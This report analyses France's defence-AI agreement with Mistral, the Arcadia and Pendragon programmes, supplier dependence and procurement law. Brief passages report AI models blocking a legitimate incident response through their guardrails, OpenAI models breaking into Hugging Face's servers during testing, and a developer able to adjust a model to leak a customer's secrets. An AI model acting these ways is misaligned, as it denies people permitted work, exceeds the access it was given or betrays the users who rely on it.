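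By June 2026, Pendragon was far enough along for the ministry to include a session on it when journalists visited AMIAD with the minister (ministère des Armées, 2026). The ministry has secured money for the current experiments but has not decided how it would deploy the system more widely after 2027. Le Gleut and colleagues want Pendragon to become a major weapons programme. They criticised the updated military programming law for aiming only at a first robotic capability by 2030, with no clear ambition for 2035.

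### Arcadia, a French alternative to Maven

Arcadia is planned command and control software, which commanders would use to follow a battle and give orders. France wants it as an alternative to Maven, which the American company Palantir developed and NATO uses.

In a traditional command chain, a drone crew that spots enemy artillery reports it to a headquarters, which checks the report, picks a weapon and passes on an order. Each step must finish before the next can start. Military planners want to replace this chain with a "kill web", a network in which every sensor, commander and weapon can exchange data directly. AI would sort the incoming reports, point out the important ones and suggest responses.

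The senators describe Arcadia as the work of a consortium of Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI, the AI business of the aerospace group Safran, but do not explain what each company contributes. Mistral's most likely contribution is a model that reads written reports and lets staff officers question the system in ordinary French, but this is a guess based on what the company sells.

General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, said in June 2026 that the army had already tried Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. Orion 26 ran from October 2025 to April 2026, and its land part tested new technology for commanding an army corps and a division, according to Ebbutt in *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise 'Orion 26'*. Euronews (2026) reported that the next trial was at a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June. That exercise is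 about interoperability, so it could show whether Arcadia exchanges data with allied systems, but it could reveal much less about whether Arcadia helps a general make better decisions.

The senators used the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, during American strikes on 28 February 2026 to show what can happen when wrong or outdated data enter a system that helps people choose targets. Several sources blamed the bombing on targeting errors by Maven, but the senators did not take a position on who was responsible.

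The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026, but the forces will not use it operationally before the end of 2027, according to Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*. Three weeks later, Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) still described it as something France wanted to create. In that article, the chief of the defence staff explained that control of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could not rely on China or the United States for that control.

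Mistral's place in the finished system is not certain either. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) described a multi-billion-euro programme whose contracts were still open. Thales had built its own competing system in five months and planned to bid for every layer of Arcadia. It faced competition from Systematic and ChapsVision, two software companies outside the consortium the senators named. So the versions tried in exercises look like prototypes, and contributing to them does not guarantee a company a contract.

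This competition is also the best reason to treat Arcadia as separate from the Mistral agreement. The ministry could perhaps order a Mistral model for Arcadia under the agreement, but it needs other contracts for the rest of the system. Mistral could also join the programme as a subcontractor, for example through its partnership with Airbus (2026), which covers military aerospace applications.

### Arcadia's failure to win European funding

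La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (October 2026) reported that France had failed to obtain European funding for Arcadia. The successful projects brought together about ten manufacturers from several countries, while Arcadia seemed, for the time being, too French. The French version, *IA militaire* (2026), used the phrase "trop franco-français", a common complaint about projects in which the French deal only with each other.

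On this account, the problem was who took part. Airbus is a European group, but Mistral, Thales and Safran are all French. La Lettre did not attribute the decision to the quality of Mistral's models or to a failed trial. The words "for the time being" leave open the possibility of another application with more foreign partners.

Germany had raised a related objection a month earlier. According to *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026), internal notes seen by Politico showed that Berlin feared replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on France. France makes almost the same argument against Maven. Features such as French companies and French control make Arcadia attractive to Paris but harder to sell to the allies who might share its cost.

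Another European source of money is SAFE, an EU scheme that lends governments money for joint defence purchases. France obtained €15.1 billion under the scheme and plans to spend €490 million of this on drones but nothing on AI, according to Le Gleut and colleagues. Unless that changes or partners join, France will probably have to pay for most of Arcadia itself.

The setback does not directly affect the Mistral agreement, which the ministry signed without any reported European contribution. A naval staff could order an assistant from Mistral even if Arcadia never entered service.

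### Uses that the trade press inferred

In early 2026, before officials had described any uses, Army Recognition inferred that the army might use Mistral's tools not only for manuals and maintenance libraries but also for:

- analysing captured documents or material from open sources
- indexing lessons from past operations
- preparing briefing packs
- turning scanned field reports into searchable data

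According to the publication, the army would gain mainly from faster staff work, not from automating lethal action. The contract tool fits that forecast, but a role in Pendragon would go well beyond it.

There is no public confirmation that a unit has used Mistral's products for any of the suggested purposes, though all of them are reasonable. Even an officer who translates a manual with AI may be using GenIAl.intradef, the assistant that the armed forces ministry opened to all its staff almost a year before the agreement.

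AMIAD also has AI projects with no reported link to Mistral, so a new use of AI in the French forces is not necessarily evidence that the Mistral agreement is working. For example, the agency supports Proteus, an army project that puts a 20 mm cannon on a vehicle to shoot down drones. AI tracks several targets at once and helps the crew aim.

### Evidence of benefits

There is very little public evidence on whether the agreement has been worth the money. There are no published figures for how many people in the ministry use Mistral's products, how much time the products save or how often the models make mistakes. Mistral AI's page on its work with AMIAD gives no results either.

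Defence brought in between 10 and 15% of Mistral's revenue in May 2026, according to AFP. This is only weak evidence of how the agreement has been used. The figure covers all of Mistral's defence business, so the French ministry's spending cannot be worked out from it, and even that spending would not prove that the tools were useful.

AMIAD may have better evidence that it has not made public. Le Gleut and colleagues reported that a cell called SANGRIA evaluates algorithms intended for defence systems. It examines the whole system around a model, including how people supervise it and take back control. Such an evaluation of the contract tool, for instance, would cover the lawyer's checks as well as the text the model produces.

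Companies have been more willing to publish impressive numbers for other French tools. Theatrum Belli summarised a report by GICAT, a defence industry association, on AI systems including Thales's assistant ANTICIPE. The stated goals are to cut a decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes, handle a hundred times more information with the same staff and shorten operator training by 30%. At a NATO exercise in October 2023, ten operators with ANTICIPE reportedly rivalled the alliance's headquarters at Brunssum, which has about a thousand.

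Most of these figures are goals, and they come from an association that represents sellers. The exercise result would be striking if both teams did the same work and independent judges scored their decisions for quality as well as speed. None of the figures concerns Mistral, and results from a tool for command posts may have little bearing on a tool that drafts contracts. The same report warned that generative AI can invent facts when it writes summaries.

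The DGA could easily run a fair test of the contract tool. It could give similar files to two groups of buyers, one with the tool and one without, and compare the total time each group took, including corrections. Lawyers who did not know which group had written each draft could count the errors. The ministry could publish the totals without revealing the contracts.

### The Senate's view of the pace of adoption

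The Senate's July 2026 report is the most detailed recent public assessment of how quickly the French armed forces are adopting AI. The senators found that the forces were still far from the scale required. They considered Pendragon a necessary step but too small, and found that work on drones, AI and command systems often followed separate plans with separate funding.

Difficulty collecting data is one cause of the slow pace. AMIAD told the senators that it still collects much of its data by hand. Staff often move files on physical media and sometimes have to travel to a unit or a company to fetch them. Some useful data are lost because operators who train on drones often erase the recordings once they are no longer needed for the exercise. This also affects Mistral's models, since the company cannot fine-tune them on erased data.

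AMIAD has grown quickly. It had 202 staff in March 2026, including 29 researchers, and expected to have more than 300 by 2027. The senators also mention a new instruction on AMIAD's organisation, dated 8 January 2026, the day the ministry announced the Mistral agreement.

The report is mainly about drones and combat, so it provides little evidence of how many officials use AI for letters or contracts. Office tools may have spread faster than the senators' overall assessment suggests. For combat, the senators considered outdated doctrine, organisation and equipment plans a greater danger to France than a lag in technology. A contract with Mistral can supply models and engineers, but the forces still have to decide how to use AI in combat.

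## Does the agreement make the ministry dependent on Mistral?

The agreement probably makes the ministry dependent on Mistral for new versions, repairs and specialist help, but much less so for running a model it already holds. The extent of the dependence is determined by contract terms that neither side has published, and by how many tools the services build around Mistral's products.

In its release of 19 June 2026, which AASSDN reproduced, the ministry wrote that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control the dependencies it accepts. It does not promise complete independence. A French supplier whose models run on French machines fits that aim because France can regulate the company and guard the computers, though this argument is stronger for some parts of the arrangement than for others.

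### Mistral's owners

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, but the company has since raised money on three continents. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led the round. One of the two co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund, belongs to the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

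| Origin | Some investors in the September 2026 round |
|---|---|
| France | Bpifrance (the public investment bank), BNP Paribas, Eurazeo |
| Rest of Europe | Scaleup Europe Fund, the chip-equipment maker ASML, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg |
| United States | PSG Equity, funds managed by BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics |

Having many foreign investors does not in itself put Mistral under foreign control. If the whole €3 billion bought new shares, the investors in this round together received at most about 14% of the company. Mistral did not publish shareholdings or voting rights, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how the votes are divided.

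The French economy minister could also refuse a sale of Mistral to an American group, or allow it only if the company kept serving the armed forces. Foreign investors need the minister's authorisation before they take control of a French company in certain sensitive fields, including defence work and research on AI for sensitive uses.

French ownership offers less protection against ordinary commercial pressure. Mistral operates in 20 countries and has more than 125 large corporate customers. If a car maker and the navy needed the same Mistral engineers at the same time, only a contract clause could guarantee the navy priority.

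### Exposure to foreign law

An incident in June 2026 supports the ministry's case. A US export-control directive forced the American company Anthropic to cut customers off from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). An army that relied on either model could have lost access to it because of a US government decision.

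A model on the ministry's own servers does not carry this risk, because no foreign government can disconnect it and no foreign court can make the supplier hand over prompts the supplier does not have. These advantages come from where the model runs rather than who made it, so an American or Chinese open model would also keep working on an isolated French network.

Mistral's nationality matters more for the updates and engineers the ministry needs after installation. A US directive to American companies does not bind a French one in the same way, so Mistral could probably keep providing both. US export rules could still affect it, however, because they can also cover American technology that a foreign company uses.

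Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, gave Nolan another reason to avoid Chinese models, saying a developer could adjust a model to leak secrets from a customer's systems. Stock was promoting a competing product, but the risk is real, and engineers cannot rule it out by inspecting the weights. An isolated network would make such a leak much harder but would not stop a model from giving subtly bad answers, so the ministry has good reason to prefer a developer that French authorities can question.

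### American chips

The ministry's argument is weakest on hardware. Mistral trained Large 4, its largest model, for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The processors are in Mistral's own European data centres, but Nvidia is American. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the ministry's ASGARD supercomputer together with Orange, is also American.

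If the United States stopped selling such equipment to France, the machines already installed would keep running. The ministry would have problems later, when parts failed, when the chips' software needed security fixes or when more staff wanted access. It could reduce the disruption by storing spare parts.

A ban would affect Mistral sooner than the ministry, since Mistral needs new processors to train better models. The ministry would keep its current model, but Mistral would fall further behind its competitors. Buying from Mistral cannot end France's dependence on non-European processors, and no European manufacturer sells comparable ones on the same scale.

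### How good the models are

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026. On coding and cybersecurity tests, it is among the best open models but well behind the best closed American ones. The scores below come from Mistral, apart from the Mythos 5.1 result, which Nolan reported.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Leading comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding tasks in a command-line terminal | 41% | GLM-5.3 (open, Chinese) 40%; Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (closed) 60.9% |
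| FrontierCode 2.0, code good enough for a project to accept | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open, Chinese) 19.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, finding and repairing software flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57% |
| Blind comparison of coding answers | Preferred to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 preferred to Large 4 in 78% of cases |

On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5.1 completed almost 50% more tasks than Large 4. That gap would matter to a military cyber unit whose opponents used the stronger model. It may matter much less to an office that drafts letters, and none of these tests measures how well a model summarises a French naval report.

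Mistral's position among open models is not secure either. FrenchWeb wrote that its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are progressing so quickly that open weights alone no longer set Mistral apart. Nolan cited tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the preview version of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral has since made the model more efficient.

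Size also limits where the ministry can run Large 4. The model has a trillion weights, which take up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, some forty times as much as the 24-billion-weight model that fits on a portable drive. It uses only 49 billion weights for each token, which saves computing, but the server still has to hold the full trillion in memory. The ministry could run Large 4 in a data centre, but a frigate or a vehicle would need a smaller, less capable model.

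A better model is also of little use if its guardrails block the work it is needed for. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during testing. Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. A military cyber team could face the same problem, but with an open-weight model it can change the guardrails itself if the licence allows.

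### If Mistral failed or changed hands

Mistral has €3 billion of new money, so it is unlikely to disappear soon. If it did, or if a new owner dropped defence customers, the ministry could keep using the models stored on its servers as long as its licence lasted. Stock told Nolan that once a model's weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

If Mistral's support ended, the ministry would lose all the work the company does after delivery, including repairing faults in the chat software, closing newly discovered security holes and training the next model. A summariser might work well for another year or two, but a coding assistant would become outdated sooner because programming tools change constantly.

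Moving to another supplier would be easiest for simple uses. A language model takes in text and returns text, so engineers can often replace one with another behind the same chat window. They would have to repeat any fine-tuning and testing, as they would for a new Mistral model. The ministry could reuse the training examples and test questions, so they are more valuable to it in the long run than any single set of fine-tuned weights.

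Finished software is harder to replace than open model weights. A service that used Mistral's open weights with its own software could change supplier fairly easily, but one that also relied on Mistral's tools for building AI agents and searching documents would have to rebuild much of its system. Mistral wrote in its funding announcement that its customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability", but it also presented itself as the one company that offers models, computing and applications together.

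### What could reduce the dependence

The ministry has several possible safeguards, but only some of them are documented.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The ability to keep running and adapting a model | Mistral has released Large 4's weights; the ministry has not confirmed that it uses them |
| AMIAD's own engineers | The ability to repair, adapt and replace models | AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026; the number who work on Mistral's products is not public |
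| Other suppliers | A credible alternative if price or quality disappoints | Several companies compete for Arcadia; no second supplier of general language models has been named |
| Terms on data and fine-tuned weights | The results of work the ministry has paid for | None |

Open weights are the best documented of the four, but a custom licence can restrict who may use a model, what they may use it for and their right to pass on modified versions. Franzen reported before the release that Mistral would use such a licence for Large 4. The Mistral agreement may give the ministry broader rights, and may also cover models whose weights Mistral does not publish.

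The other safeguards depend on AMIAD's engineers, because a copy of the weights helps little if nobody in the ministry can run them efficiently or retrain them. The CEA's experience with Maïa suggests that a French public body can build its own platform around Mistral's models, though the CEA still renewed its agreement with the company.

The evidence about other suppliers comes mainly from Arcadia, the planned command system. The armed forces want to keep that programme open to competition, according to La Lettre's *Thales* (2026). Thales, Systematic and ChapsVision could supply much of a command system, but they could not necessarily replace Mistral's language models. AMIAD could prepare cheaply for a change of supplier by running each new Mistral model and two or three rival open models through the same tests. The results would show how much quality the ministry would lose by switching.

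Contract terms could address the remaining dependence. The ministry would be well protected if it owned the fine-tuned weights, could keep using Mistral's unpublished models after the agreement ended, and had the right to a copy of the software needed to maintain them. It would also want Mistral to delete defence data after each job and warn it of any change of ownership. The ministry may have obtained all these terms, but the public cannot check.

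### The comparison with Palantir

The experience of France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, is a warning about how long it takes to leave a supplier. The DGSI uses data-analysis software from the American company Palantir and renewed that contract around the end of 2025, about when the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of its agreement. Six months later, the DGSI chose to replace Palantir with ArgonOS, a platform from the French company ChapsVision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*).

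Lecornu, by then prime minister, announced the switch from Palantir on 16 June 2026, along with a large investment in French-controlled AI. He said he wanted real digital and AI autonomy for France (Euronews, *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm*, 2026). The fear that Washington might block access to Palantir's software was part of the background (Baba Aissa, *La France coupe les ponts avec Palantir*, 2026).

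The DGSI's transition away from Palantir will take years, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*. Such a platform connects many databases, controls who may see each record and shapes how analysts work. The agency has to move all of this without interrupting investigations.

Replacing a chat assistant should be much easier. The ministry would come closer to the DGSI's position if it let Mistral's software connect its databases and run its daily procedures. Its supplier would be French rather than American, which would remove the risk of a foreign cut-off, but changing suppliers would still be difficult.

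The DGSI belongs to the interior ministry, so its choice does not bind the armed forces, but they face a similar problem. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* described reliance on American technology as a central issue for the French forces' freedom of action. Because NATO uses Palantir's Maven, French officers will probably work with American software in allied headquarters even if Arcadia succeeds.

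Replacing Palantir with ChapsVision could create a new dependence. ChapsVision's platform is due to equip a large part of the French administration as well as the DGSI, according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026). If it becomes the standard across the state, a future government may find it as hard to replace as Palantir.

### Defence AI as an essential security interest

Three days after Lecornu's announcement, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest of the French state. She said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The declaration's main practical purpose is to let the ministry buy AI faster.

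The ministry's release refers only to European law, but the relevant rule is Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article has two parts:

- A state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.
- A state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material.

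The second part allows a government to buy military equipment without the usual advertising and competition. It covers only equipment on a list that EU governments drew up in 1958, long before modern software, and its use must not distort competition for products that are not specifically military. The EU Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly and expects a state to show why it needed to depart from the rules in each case.

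Vautrin's declaration puts France's view of the technology on record, which should help the ministry justify an exception, but it does not automatically exempt every AI purchase. The ministry would still have to explain why a particular contract could not go through an ordinary or defence procedure.

The ministry argued that it needs speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers together, and that traditional purchasing often cannot provide all three. Vautrin said that delays of months could fall to weeks where necessary. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision. The ministry said in June that the agency would introduce measures over the following months to speed up purchases and defend the ministry's specific interests, but it did not describe the measures.

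### Whether office tools count as defence AI

In its release, the ministry defined defence AI as AI built into systems that allow force to be used or suppressed. An armed robot clearly fits this definition, but a tool that drafts letters does not, even if military officers use it.

Among the uses that Thierry reported from AMIAD, the robotic combat unit Pendragon is well within the definition. The tool for writing arms contracts is probably outside it, since it helps the ministry buy weapons but is not part of a weapon. A naval planning tool is harder to classify because it could just arrange port calls and fuel, or it could help a staff decide where a frigate should attack.

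Vautrin's explanation was broader than the definition. She said the decision was crucial for cybersecurity, intelligence and preparing the forces, as well as for operations. An official buying a document summariser for an intelligence staff could cite her speech to justify using the faster route, but a competitor could use the definition to challenge that choice.

EU case law favours the narrower reading. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered a turntable that the Finnish defence forces had bought for electronic-warfare exercises without a tender. It held that equipment with very similar civilian uses counts as military only if its maker specially designed or substantially modified it for military use. A standard chat assistant would almost certainly fail this test, but a Mistral model extensively fine-tuned for a targeting system would be more likely to pass.

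A single agreement can cover both. The EU's 2014 procurement directive allows a buyer to award a mixed contract outside the ordinary rules if part of it falls under Article 346 and there are objective reasons not to split it. The buyer may not combine the parts just to avoid the rules. The Mistral agreement predates the June decision, so these conditions matter mainly for whatever replaces it. The ministry would need a reason beyond convenience to put office software and combat AI in one new contract.

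### Speed against competition

Faster purchasing of AI has a military benefit, because a purchase that takes a year can leave the forces with an outdated model. Mistral raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41% in three weeks of further training, so a ministry that took nine months to compare offers would be judging products that their makers had already replaced.

The drawback is that fewer companies may get a chance to compete. Vautrin said the decision would bring in new suppliers faster, particularly promising start-ups. It could, because a small company may not survive a long tender. But a start-up that AMIAD has never heard of cannot apply for a contract the ministry does not advertise. The companies that gain most could be those that already have contacts in the ministry, including Mistral.

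Weaker competition also makes it harder to know whether a price is fair. The head of the DGA, Patrick Pailloux, told deputies in April 2026 that most of its investment already goes through contracts without competition, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing. He said the state would simplify its procedures but keep checking suppliers' costs and margins. Such checks work reasonably well for a submarine, where auditors can count steel and working hours. They are harder for a language model, because the developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers and can choose how much to charge each one.

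Pailloux also described a way to buy quickly without giving up competition. To find drones that could intercept Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones, the DGA invited several manufacturers to its test centres, where they flew their drones by day and modified them overnight. The DGA was ready to place orders once a few designs worked safely and hit their targets at least 20 to 30% of the time. AMIAD could run a similar trial of language models in a few days, since it can install several open models and test them on the same documents.

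Secrecy is a separate problem. Without public notices, rivals cannot challenge an unjustified award, and Parliament has even less information than it does now. The ministry could publish yearly totals that reveal nothing sensitive, such as the number of contracts it awarded under the exception and the share that went to first-time suppliers. These would also show whether the start-ups had become suppliers.

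### The DGA's new contract clauses

Pailloux is behind the DGA's revision of its contract clauses in the autumn of 2026, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). The DGA wants to require open architectures so that weapons systems can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD. These designs have documented connections that let other companies add or replace parts.

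Pailloux had told deputies in April that frigates, fighter aircraft and tanks have become computers, but that for a long time the state did not impose digital standards on their manufacturers. He wanted the forces to be able to add sensors, retrieve the data and connect systems quickly, without going back to the manufacturer and starting a long new contract each time.

This dependence is different from the one on Mistral and possibly more serious, because the ministry can download another language model but cannot replace a frigate so easily. If the original manufacturer controls every connection to the ship's combat system, neither AMIAD nor Mistral can add anything to it without the manufacturer's cooperation.

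Open architectures would also make Mistral easier to replace. If a planning tool exchanged data with the ship through a standard connection, the navy could replace the tool's model without changing the rest. But the new clauses would also have to give the navy the right to use the ship's data for training and testing, or the new supplier would start with far less information than the old one.

The DGA can write such terms into new contracts, but for ships and aircraft already in service it may have to negotiate changes with manufacturers that have little reason to agree. Pailloux told deputies that 90% of French arms spending stays in France, so many of the companies that would have to open their systems are French. The ministry would be using its purchasing power to reduce its dependence on domestic suppliers.
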